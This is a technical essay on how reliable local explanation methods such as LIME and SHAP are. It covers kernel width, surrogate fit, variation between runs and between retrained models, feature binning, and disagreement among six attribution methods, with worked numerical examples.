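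| Random forest, Compas | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Decision tree, Compas | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The gain for the logistic regression on Compas matters most, because such a simple model ought to be easy to explain linearly. LIME recovered only 52% of the features the model used, and S-LIME recovered all of them. S-LIME brought no improvement for the forest or the tree. Their scores are constant within each region, so a sufficiently narrow S-LIME explanation is again all zeros, this time correctly. Because an all-zero explanation is useless, Gaudel and colleagues suggest a wider neighbourhood or a rule-based explanation for such models.

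### Choosing a width

Gaudel and colleagues recommend choosing the width that maximises R². In their experiments on models whose important features were known, the explanations included the most of those features at about the widths where R² peaked. The best widths for three inputs to the ResNet were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, so no single width would have suited the whole dataset.

This advice is useful for finding out which features a model uses, but the ripple shows its limits. For any smooth model with a non-zero slope, S-LIME's R² approaches 1 as the width goes to zero, so maximising it tends to favour something close to the gradient. The gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is of little use to a loan applicant considering a large change in debt. Kopper similarly objects to relying on fidelity in LIME itself, because many different lines fit well when the neighbourhood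 is so small that "local" means a single observation.

Kopper suggests taking the smallest width at which the weights are still stable. To test this, he simulated data in which a feature had a slope of 5 up to a certain value and 0 beyond it. Widths between roughly 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the correct local slope. Wider ones gave weights closer to the average slope over the whole range, and below 0.1 the weights varied widely over 100 repetitions. With a linear model, any width that wasn't too small worked, but the range of good widths narrowed as the model became more nonlinear. This limits the method because nonlinear models are the ones people need explanations for, and outside a simulation nobody knows the correct slope to aim for.

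*Regional Explanations* (2026) reports the same difficulty on the German credit dataset, which has 1,000 applicants and 20 features. A slight change in width could greatly change LIME's weights for a random forest, and there was no definite way to choose between the two sets of weights without knowing each feature's true local importance.

Even when a study reports its width, the number can be hard to interpret. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 normally distributed samples and a width of 0.1, "to preserve locality". That width is reasonable if the samples lie within a few tenths of the input, but if they are as spread out as the data, it is the width at which the wine explanation collapsed.

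Sarpong and Commey describe locality as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should represent nearby alternatives. Distance is only one way to choose them. They mention MAPLE, which uses an ensemble of decision trees to decide which training examples count as neighbours and then fits a line to those examples. For example, two applicants could be neighbours because the trees treat them alike, even if their incomes are far apart.

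### How well the lines fit trained classifiers

A linear surrogate can fit the model's decision boundary badly even where a straight line would fit it well. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach (2019), in *FAT Forensics*, illustrated this with "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. Near the input they chose, an almost vertical line would have matched the boundary, but the surrogate's line was tilted because samples from elsewhere in the crescents influenced the fit. Better distance weights could correct the tilt, though Sokol and colleagues point out that a weighting that works in general is hard to find. A small decision tree fitted this part of the boundary much better.

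That is a single picture of a single input. White and dAvila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, checked the random forest example from LIME's own online tutorial, which classifies iris flowers. In about 20% of the explanations, the surrogate's score for the flower differed by more than 0.4 from the forest's probability. The tutorial's readers would not have noticed, because the charts show the weights and the forest's probability but not the surrogate's score. (The software does compute that score, along with R².)

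The linear surrogate's score can be above 1, which is impossible for a probability. *An Extension of LIME with Improvement of Interpretability and Fidelity* (Shi, Du and Fan, 2020) lists six predictions by Inception, an image classifier from Google. LIME's R² ranged from 0.32 to 0.63, and three of its six scores were above 1. For one butterfly image, Inception gave a probability of 0.90 and LIME's surrogate gave 1.60. A surrogate can also match the model at the input but fit badly around it. For one Chinese text, the model's score was 0.179 and LIME's was 0.176, but R² was 0.48.

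*To trust or not to trust an explanation* (2021) separated these properties in a larger study, using a tool called LEAF. It applies four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Local fidelity | How well the line's classes match the model's on samples around the input |
| Local concordance | How close the line's score is to the model's at the input itself, using only the features shown to the user |
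| Reiteration similarity | How much the sets of selected features overlap when the explanation is repeated |
| Prescriptivity | Whether moving the input to the line's decision boundary also brings it to the model's |

In one example, a random forest used ten features, mainly personality traits, to predict whether someone frequently consumed caffeine. It gave one person a score of 0.72. With four features shown, local fidelity was 0.762 for LIME and only 0.375 for SHAP, but SHAP did better on the other three measures. SHAP's top four features brought the score to 0.67, a concordance of about 0.95, compared with an average of 0.78 for LIME. SHAP also selected the same features in all 50 runs, while LIME's selection varied, and following SHAP's line brought the person closer to the model's boundary than following LIME's did.

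SHAP doesn't fit a line to the samples around an input, so LEAF constructs one from SHAP's attributions, using each feature's distance from its background value. LIME is designed to fit such samples, and the study acknowledges that the fidelity measure may favour it. SHAP's low fidelity score of 0.375 is a good reason not to use its attributions as a local surrogate, but it doesn't show that they are wrong as Shapley values.

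The full experiment covered four datasets with 10 to 279 features, six types of classifier, and 100 inputs per combination, each explained 50 times. On the caffeine data, LIME's fidelity was high only for the linear classifier, logistic regression and the random forest. For the neural network and the support vector machine (a classifier with a curved boundary), fidelity was very poor with both methods, and showing more features barely helped. Prescriptivity was reliably good only for the linear and logistic models. These two models had the best explanations on this dataset but classified only 58% and 59% of new cases correctly, compared with 90% for the neural network and 93% for the support vector machine.

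LIME's selection of features was also highly repeatable only for the linear and logistic models. SHAP's selection was perfectly repeatable on this dataset, but not on the three with more features, where it had to sample. On a heart-risk dataset, repeatability tended to fall as neural networks became larger, though not steadily, and was about the same whether or not the network's prediction was correct.

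Explanations do sometimes work, as in the study's example of a fictional 49-year-old smoker with a predicted heart risk of 0.81. SHAP's linear explanation indicated changes to three features, including a fall in systolic blood pressure from 235 to 125.5, and these changes lowered the model's score to 0.49, just below the cut-off. The example was selected because the explanation worked, and the study recommends measuring prescriptivity before relying on an explanation in this way.

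These measurements date from 2019 to 2021, but more recent ones give no sign that the problem has gone away. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* tested LIME at six widths, including 0.1 and the default, on several datasets and three types of model. Its own method, HF-LIME, reduced the surrogate's typical error by 65% on average, and LEMON, an earlier variant, reduced it by 47%. For a random forest on diabetes data at a width of 0.1, the error fell from 0.072 with LIME to 0.009 with HF-LIME. Much of LIME's error was therefore avoidable, although 0.072 is already small if the score is a probability.

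Recent work still treats a good fit as evidence that the weights are right. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, takes a high R² to mean that LIME's weights represent the model's local behaviour well. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) treats high fidelity as a sign of a trustworthy explanation, and notes that R² can be negative when the surrogate does worse than a constant.

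White and d'Avila Garcez had already found a case where this inference fails. They used LIME's line to estimate how far one feature would have to change to flip the model's decision, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.25 of the true change. For a neural network that predicted credit card defaults, the line had an adjusted R² of about 0.7 and gave the right class for over 94% of the test cases, but only 12% of its estimates were correct. On four other datasets, 14% to 30% were correct, even though they had switched off the ranges, tripled the number of samples and tried several widths. The paper concedes that LIME was not designed for this task, but a reader who sees "income +0.20" may well attempt it.

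A small error in LIME's score can cause a large error in the advice based on it. On the credit data, LIME's score was off by 0.08 on average. Suppose the model's score is 0.40, LIME's score is 0.48, and the cut-off is 0.5. The model's score has to rise by 0.10, but LIME's has to rise by only 0.02. Even if the slope of LIME's line is exactly right, the recommended change is only a fifth of what is needed.

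A better fit reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. White and d'Avila Garcez's method, CLEAR, allows curved terms and selects samples on both sides of the decision boundary. In one experiment on census data, its adjusted R² was 0.97 and it classified 98% of cases correctly, but only 59% of its estimates were within 0.25 of the true change.

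## One loan refusal explained several times by SHAP

A neural network trained on German credit records gave one loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. One run of SHAP gave the size of the loan, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan as the three main reasons. Another run on the same network and applicant gave three completely different reasons: savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

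*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, which reports the case, calls the applicant Alice. She would presumably respond to one list by asking for a smaller loan and to the other by saving more. The researchers ran SHAP five times in all:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
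| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

Existing credits came second in one run and eleventh in another. No feature made the top three more than three times.

Alice's case is far from typical, though. For the median applicant in the German test data, the same three features were the top three in at least four of the five runs.

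### Where the variation comes from

The official SHAP tutorials often use about 100 rows of background data, and a different random draw of 100 rows gives slightly different attributions.

Small changes in attributions can change how features rank. The earlier two-feature model scores 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. When SHAP explains its score for (1,1), the first feature's attribution is the share of background rows equal to (0,1), plus half the share equal to (0,0). The second feature's attribution is the share equal to (1,0), plus half the share equal to (0,0). If all four kinds of row are equally common, both features get 0.375. But a random draw of 100 rows might contain 27 of (0,1), 23 of (1,0) and 25 of each of the others, which gives attributions of 0.395 and 0.355. Another draw might contain 23 of (0,1) and 27 of (1,0), which reverses the ranking even though each attribution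 differs by only 0.04 between the two draws.

Sampling subsets of features adds more variation. German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, of which the researchers could afford to evaluate 1,024 per explanation. (In the LEAF study, too, SHAP's choice of features stopped being perfectly repeatable once it had to sample.)

Retraining can also change an explanation, because training involves random choices such as a neural network's starting weights. Two equally accurate models may use the features differently, so each explanation can be right about its own model.

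To compare these sources, the researchers varied two random seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices. Changing the explainer seed redrew the background rows for the same model, while changing the model seed retrained the model with the explainer's settings unchanged. Five values of a seed give five explanations of each prediction, and so ten pairs to compare.

The separation is imperfect because the explainer seed doesn't control which feature subsets the software samples. On German Credit, redrawn background rows and redrawn subsets both contribute to the differences. The study's other main datasets have at most ten features, so Kernel SHAP, the standard estimator, can cover every subset, and essentially only the background rows vary.

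### How often the reasons changed

The main experiments covered four datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. With randomly drawn background rows, the top three changed most often for the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. These are its results with 100 background rows and the trained model held fixed:

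| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs with different top threes | Pairs with different leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income (US census survey) | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit (loan delinquency) | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On German Credit and Diabetes, the leading feature usually stayed the same, and the changes were mostly lower down the list. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature changed at least once across the five runs for 67.7% of the borrowers.

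The researchers wanted to know whether such differences were larger than expected from random variation, so they set a threshold. They took a ranking and shuffled it slightly. Each extra pair of features in the wrong order made a shuffled ranking less likely, multiplying its probability by between 0.3 and 0.5. The threshold is the average difference between two rankings shuffled this way. They measured the difference between two top-three lists as the share of features on either list that are not on both. This is 0 for identical lists, 0.5 if one feature has changed, 0.8 if two have and 1 if all three have.

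For German Credit the threshold was 0.298. The smallest possible change is 0.5, so any change exceeds the threshold, even a swap between third and fourth place. The study's percentages, reported as the share of comparisons that exceed the random reference, therefore show in practice how often the top three changed.

The results looked very different under the usual distance measure, which treats each explanation as a point, with one coordinate per feature, and takes the straight-line distance between points. The share of comparisons above the threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. But the threshold is lenient, because it is the typical distance between two random divisions of a total attribution of 0.4 among the features. The lowest threshold, for 16 features, works out at about 0.13, whereas the reversal in the two-feature example is a distance of less than 0.06. Staying below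 the threshold shows only that rerunning SHAP changes the explanation less than dividing the credit at random would.

The researchers describe their references as pragmatic yardsticks and say that exceeding one doesn't prove statistical significance or practical harm. The plain frequencies in the table are easier to interpret, and the 42.9% doesn't depend on a reference.

The top three features agreed less often on a dataset with many more features. On records of 420 heart patients with 278 features each, the top three differed in 78% to 84% of the comparisons, and the leading feature differed in 34% to 38%.

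Uncertain predictions (probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6) generally had more variable explanations than confident ones (above 0.9 or below 0.1). But on Give Me Some Credit, explanations of confident predictions varied as much or more for several types of model. The researchers suggest that the attributions for these predictions are small and close together, so a little noise reorders them. This fits the data, in which only 6.7% of borrowers became delinquent. A predicted risk of 3% is confident but close to the average, so SHAP has a difference of only about 0.04 to divide among ten features.

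Retraining the model generally changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets, but less on the two large ones. That makes sense if models trained on more data differ less from one another, while the background stays at 100 rows regardless of dataset size.

### Whether better sampling helps

Using more background rows reduces the disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 rows to 1,600 cut the share of comparisons with different top threes from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows cut it to about zero, as expected when there are no more rows to sample. On German Credit, using all 790 training rows still left 9% to 13% for the neural networks, presumably because the software was still sampling subsets. But even with 100 rows, explaining 9,000 borrowers once took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

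Some applications need fewer background rows. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute, tried backgrounds of 50 to 200 rows and found negligible differences between 150 and 200. This is evidence that the choice of rows had no large effect there, although comparing several draws of the same size would have tested this more directly.

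Choosing the rows more carefully has had mixed results. A method called Compress Then Explain picks rows that together resemble the whole training set. It reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit, but slightly increased it on German Credit and Diabetes. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) used background rows similar to the case being explained, which made the explanations less variable on every dataset, though for a retail store the reduction was statistically significant with only one version of SHAP. As in the comparison of a penguin with its own species, the explanation then describes how a case differs from similar cases rather than from the data as a whole.

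Clustering gives the most repeatable explanations, but they often differ from the one that the full data would give. K-means, a standard clustering method, divides the training data into groups, and SHAP uses the group centres as background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the clustered explanations had a different top three from an explanation that used the whole training set. The figure was 16% for Compress Then Explain and 6% for random rows, so repeatability alone is a poor basis for choosing among these methods.

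The researchers treat this as a change of target, not an error. That is fair, but someone who uses clustering to save time probably doesn't intend to change the target.

They mainly recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. For example, they keep only the features that rank in the top three in at least four of five runs. The median German applicant would then get three reasons, and Alice would get none. Reporting "no clear top three" for Alice is more accurate than giving either of the original lists.

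Five runs take five times as much computation as one, but the user can average them to get the benefit of a larger background. SHAP averages over background rows, so if the software covers every subset of features, the average of five runs with 100 rows each equals a single run with all 500. The user can also see how much the individual runs differed.

### Rounding an applicant's age

How data is represented before SHAP runs can also affect its output. A model might receive a person's exact age or the middle of an age band, and the people who prepare the data rarely consider explanations when choosing between them. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed that such choices can change SHAP's importance scores even when the classifier stays the same. They warned that someone could use this to make a discriminatory model look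 neutral.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the effect on individual predictions. Patel trained a random forest to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel then replaced the age in each record with the midpoint of an age band before passing the record to the unchanged forest. With three bands of equal width, for example, everyone under about 41 was given an age of 29.2. Patel used SHAP and LIME to explain predictions for the same 120 people under six such schemes.

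Both methods involve random sampling, so Patel also reran them on the exact ages to see how much the attribution for age moved by chance. A change counted as large if it exceeded 95% of these chance movements.

| Age bands | Median change in SHAP's age attribution | People with a large change in SHAP but the same predicted class | People whose class changed | LIME's median change as a multiple of its own noise |
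|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 94% | 5.8% | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 73% | 1.7% | 0.6 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 52% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 90% | 1.7% | 1.2 |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 85% | 3.3% | 1.0 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 45% | 0.8% | 0.1 |

"Large" here means large compared with SHAP's own noise, which was tiny. With ten bands holding equal numbers of people, 45% had a large change, but the median change was less than a tenth of a percentage point of probability. Only the three wide bands produced a median change of about two percentage points. Patel seems to have kept the same 40 background rows in every rerun and redrawn only the feature subsets. Redrawing the rows too would probably have increased the noise, so fewer changes would have counted as large.

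Binning hardly changed the feature rankings. The median correlation between the rankings before and after binning was at least 0.979 under every scheme, and in the median case the same three features made up the top three. A reader who looks only at the top three reasons would usually notice no change, but one who compares the sizes of the attributions for age and occupation could be misled.

Binning the ages changed LIME's results by more than the noise between runs only when there were three bands. The rankings from two runs on the same exact ages were less similar (a correlation of 0.944) than those from a run on exact ages and a run on binned ages (at least 0.986). Patel used the same random samples before and after binning, so the noise largely cancelled out in that comparison but not between the two ordinary runs. The higher correlation therefore doesn't show that binning stabilises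 LIME.

Patel's most important caveat is that binning changes the forest's input, so the shift in the attributions doesn't come only from the explainer. SHAP mixes the person's features with those of background rows, and rounding the ages before or after this mixing gives the same input. Explaining the forest with binning is therefore exactly the same as explaining the original forest for a person with a rounded age, against background rows with rounded ages. If binning changes a person's age from 20 to 29.2, they get the explanation for someone aged 29.2, which is arguably correct because the forest used that age.

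The equivalence doesn't hold for LIME, which samples exact ages and fits a straight line through the steps that the bands create. The line may smooth the steps away, which could be why LIME responded less. Patel also considers whether the line's constant term absorbs changes in the score, or whether LIME's noise hides a real effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one feature of one dataset with one type of model.

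### When equally good models disagree

Rerunning SHAP leaves the model alone, but lenders also retrain their models, and the new model may rank the features differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that if equally good models disagree in this way, no ranking of the features can have all three of the following properties. The names are familiar, but the definitions are specific to the theorem:

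- A ranking is faithful to a model if the feature with the larger attribution in that model always comes first.
- It is stable if it is the same for every one of the equally good models.
- It is complete if it puts one feature ahead of the other in every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP's attributions.)

The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Suppose there are two equally good models. Model A gives income a larger attribution than debt, and model B gives debt a larger attribution than income.
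2. A complete ranking must put one of them first. Say it is income.
3. A stable ranking is the same for both models, so income also comes first for model B.
4. To be faithful to model B, the ranking must put debt first, which contradicts step 3. If the ranking had started with debt, it would have failed for model A in the same way.

Caraker and colleagues also verified the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. They acknowledge that the argument is simple, since one list can't match two lists that contradict each other. The more interesting question is how often equally good models disagree.

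If two features are interchangeable in the data, SHAP explanations of equally accurate models must disagree about which feature matters more. Swapping the two inputs in any model that relies more on one of them produces an equally accurate model with the two attributions swapped. A training procedure with no built-in preference is equally likely to produce either model, so any fixed ranking of the two features is wrong half the time.

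Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable, and a high correlation alone doesn't make their order in an explanation unstable. In a dataset of breast tumours, SHAP ranked two measurements of tumour size, with a correlation of 0.98, in the less common order in 48% of 50 retrained models. For another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, this happened in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more important. On real loan data from Lending Club, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs, none of them unstable. An applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much.

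The theorem is about feature importance averaged over many predictions, but the proof doesn't depend on the averaging, so it also applies to one applicant's attributions if two models rank that applicant's features differently. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, the main reason given for a refusal depended on which of 25 retrained models the researchers used for 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants.

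They also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features appeared in the less common order in more than 10% of the models. One such pair is enough for a dataset to count, so this doesn't mean that 68% of explanations are unreliable. The models used random subsets of the rows and features. With that randomness switched off, retraining the same kind of model on the same data with a new seed always gave identical rankings.

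Retraining a model can change its SHAP explanations far more than SHAP's sampling does. On the tumour data, the researchers reran SHAP on a single neural network with different samples of 50 background rows, and 11% of the feature pairs were unstable. When they retrained the network instead, 87% were unstable. The dataset has only 569 cases, so this is consistent with the finding in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that retraining tends to matter more on small datasets. Using more background rows can't remove this disagreement, because the retrained models themselves differ.

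### What averaging over models buys and costs

One solution is to give up completeness and allow ties in the ranking. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) had already studied what equally good models agree on, which leads to a partial ranking that leaves some features unordered. Caraker and colleagues produce one by training several models separately and averaging each feature's attributions. As the number of models grows, the averages for two interchangeable features approach the same value, so the features should be ranked as tied.

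If one feature really is more important on average, averaging makes the order more reliable. Let Δ be the average difference between the two attributions and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. Averaging *M* models reduces the standard deviation to σ/√*M*. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, the chance of getting the order wrong falls to 5% when

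$$M \approx 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

A difference half as large as its standard deviation needs about 11 models. The number needed grows without limit as the difference approaches zero, so in practice one has to decide when to stop and declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues treat two features as tied if the average difference is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

In their tests on simulated data, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of reversed pairs from 16–19% to 3–4%. Ranking only the pairs whose confidence intervals didn't overlap reduced it further, to 0.2–3.1%, but left almost half the pairs without an order.

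The two tumour measurements were much harder to rank. Their order was wrong 45% of the time with one model, 45% with ten and 30% with 25. The reported rate with 50 is zero, but only 50 models were available, so that figure probably comes from averaging the same 50 each time. By the formula, this pair needs about 120 models.

Besides requiring more training, averaging may produce an explanation that doesn't describe any actual model. Suppose income has an attribution of 0.30 and debt 0.10 in the lender's model, and the reverse is true in an equally good model. The average is 0.20 for each, so a notice based on it would present income and debt as equally important to the applicant's refusal, even though income mattered three times as much as debt in the model that refused the loan.

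For someone debugging a model already in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend showing that model's own attributions with a warning that they are unstable. The same seems right for someone refused a loan. Only one model made the decision, so the theorem doesn't rule out a faithful and complete ranking of the reasons for it. The warning still matters to an applicant who plans to reapply, because the lender may have retrained the model by then.

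## Six explanation methods applied to the same predictions

The apparent reasons for a prediction can also change with the explanation method, even when nobody retrains the model or redraws a sample. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two of them almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen the results disagree.

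All but one of the data scientists said that attributions are not comparable between methods, so they didn't see different numbers as disagreement. They cared about which features came top (21 people), whether each feature counted for or against the prediction (19), the order of the top features (18), and the order of particular features such as salary and credit score (16). One had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal and another in which it counted against the refusal, and would trust the model only if the first was right.

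### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision like this:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | −0.35 | +0.30 |
| Income | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Savings | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Age | +0.05 | +0.02 |

The first four measures below use only the top three features, ranked by size regardless of sign. The other two use all four features.

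| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both lists have in the same place | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same place and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.80 |
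| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 0.83 |

The two explanations contradict each other about whether debt helped or hurt, yet three of the six measures are at least 0.8.

Rank agreement has the opposite weakness and can make similar lists look unrelated. If one method lists features A, B, C, D, E and the other lists F, A, B, C, D, they share four of their top five features in the same relative order, but rank agreement is 0. A softer version that gives partial credit when a feature's two ranks are close would be 0.64. On the COMPAS data described below, the softer version showed more agreement than the strict one.

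Even random rankings agree to some extent. Two random orderings of *n* features put the same feature in a given position with probability 1/*n*. If a dataset has only seven features, any two top-five lists share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6 and averages 0.71 for random lists.

### What the experiment found

The six methods were LIME, Kernel SHAP and four that use gradients. One of the four is the plain gradient. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. Gradient × input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's difference from the baseline.

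The researchers applied these methods to four kinds of data:

- COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, whom the models sorted into high and low risk of reoffending
- German Credit, the loan data familiar from earlier experiments, with 20 features per applicant
- AG News, whose sentences a neural network sorted into four topics
- 1,449 photographs, which the image classifier ResNet-18 had to recognise

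For the two tables, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, though the gradient methods can't explain the two tree-based models. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so random sampling should account for little of the disagreement.

On COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the first two methods disagreed strongly with the other two. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for more than one defendant. Rank agreement fell as the lists grew longer. The chance level is 1/7 for a list of any length, so the methods agreed more about the first places than about the later ones.

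Agreement was generally lower on German Credit. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more features give the methods more ways to differ, and the chance level of rank agreement drops from 1/7 to 1/20. But when they compared neural networks on datasets with 7 to 128 features, overall disagreement didn't change drastically. The main exception was the largest dataset, where LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much less with the other methods. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression, perhaps because a complicated model is harder to summarise.

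For the top 11 words in the news sentences, about a quarter of an average sentence, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods (chance would give about 0.02). The paper describes this low agreement as disagreement about more than 90% of the top words, which is true only if a word ranked third by one method and fourth by another counts as a disagreement. Less strict measures show moderate agreement. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4. The plain gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words, compared with 25% by chance.

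On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored image segments and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. They shared 95% of the top segments, with 92% also having the same sign and 85% the same rank. The gradient methods, which score individual pixels, hardly agreed with one another. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

The researchers conclude that disagreement may depend on how finely the image is divided. This is plausible because the segments came from outlines of whole objects, and a photograph usually contains only a few. But the comparison changed both the methods and the features, so it can't separate their effects. Pixel rankings may also exaggerate the disagreement, because two maps can highlight the same dog but rank its pixels quite differently.

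### Disagreement about a linear model

Complexity can't be the whole story, because exact explanations can disagree even about a linear model. Suppose a lender computes

score = 3 × income + 2 × savings

where both features are in standard deviations above or below the average. An applicant has an income of −1 and savings of +2, so the score is 1.

| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | +3 | +2 |
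| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP (all compared with the average applicant) | −3 | +4 |

The rows differ on which feature matters more and on the sign of income, although neither involves sampling or approximation. Both are correct. Income gets +3 in one row because a higher income would raise the score, and −3 in the other because this applicant's below-average income has lowered it. Gradient methods on COMPAS split into the same two groups.

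Han and colleagues trace such differences to the neighbourhood and the measure of error that each method uses. In symbols, for a model *f* and an input *x*₀, each method picks the linear model

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

Here ξ is a random alteration of the input, 𝒵 is the distribution that it comes from (the neighbourhood), and ℓ is the error that *g* should keep small. The six methods correspond to these choices:

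| Method | Altered copies of the input | What *g* has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Almost no random noise added | The model's slopes |
| SmoothGrad | More random noise added | The model's slopes |
| Gradient × input | All features shrunk very slightly, by the same factor | The model's slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | All features shrunk by the same random factor between 0 and 1 | The model's slopes |
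| LIME | Random features set to zero, with weights that favour small changes | The model's scores |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to zero, with weights that yield Shapley values | The model's scores |

Setting a feature to zero here stands for replacing it with its background value.

Their result that every linear explanation of a non-linear model fails in some neighbourhood, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem, has a short proof. Define the distance between the model and the set 𝒢 of all linear models as the largest error that even the best linear model makes:

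$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_x\ \ell(f,g,x)$$

Any linear explanation is a member of 𝒢, so its error is at least *d* at some point. The explanation therefore fails in a neighbourhood that contains that point. The theorem is correct but fairly weak, because that neighbourhood may be far from any input the user cares about.

It also doesn't explain the disagreement over the lender's linear model, for which *d* is zero. One line fits that model perfectly everywhere, and the methods differ only in how they express it. The gradient's +3 is the change in the model's output per standard deviation of income, while SHAP's −3 is the change from replacing the average income with the applicant's. Multiplying the gradient by the applicant's standardized income gives the SHAP value.

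No such conversion works for a curved model. Sarpong and Commey use the example score 1 − *e*^(−5*x*), which rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. At *x* = 1, gradient × input gives the feature 0.034, because the curve is almost flat there. Integrated Gradients, starting from *x* = 0, gives it 0.993, the score's entire rise between the two points.

Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by a test they call model recovery, which requires an explanation of a linear model to return the model's weights. For continuous features, this test favours the gradient and SmoothGrad, which return +3 and +2 for the lender's model. The test is useful for someone who wants the model's weights. But an applicant who asks what held the score down needs the −3, so choosing a method by this test depends partly on assuming that the user wants the weights.

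Their better argument against methods that only switch features on and off is that such methods can miss what happens between those two settings. If the score is sin(π*x*), it is 0 both at the input *x* = 1 and at the baseline *x* = 0, so SHAP gives the feature an attribution of 0, even though the score rises to 1 at *x* = 0.5.

### A feature that copies another

Two SHAP explanations can differ as sharply as SHAP and the gradient do. Suppose a model outputs the value of feature 1 and ignores feature 2, which always equals feature 1 in the data. Both features average 0, and we want to explain the model's score of 1 at the input (1,1).

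The usual version of SHAP uses independent filling, so revealing feature 2 leaves the expected score at 0. The version that Sundararajan and Najmi criticised uses conditional filling. In that version, revealing that feature 2 is 1 implies that feature 1 is also 1, so the expected score rises to 1.

| Order of revealing | Independent filling: credit to features 1 and 2 | Conditional filling: credit to features 1 and 2 |
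|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 first | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Feature 2 first | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Average (the Shapley values) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The first model doesn't use feature 2, which seems to favor independent filling. A second model, which computes 11 × feature 1 − 10 × feature 2, makes the same predictions on every input that occurs, because the two features are always equal. For this model, independent filling gives 11 and −10, while conditional filling still gives 0.5 and 0.5.

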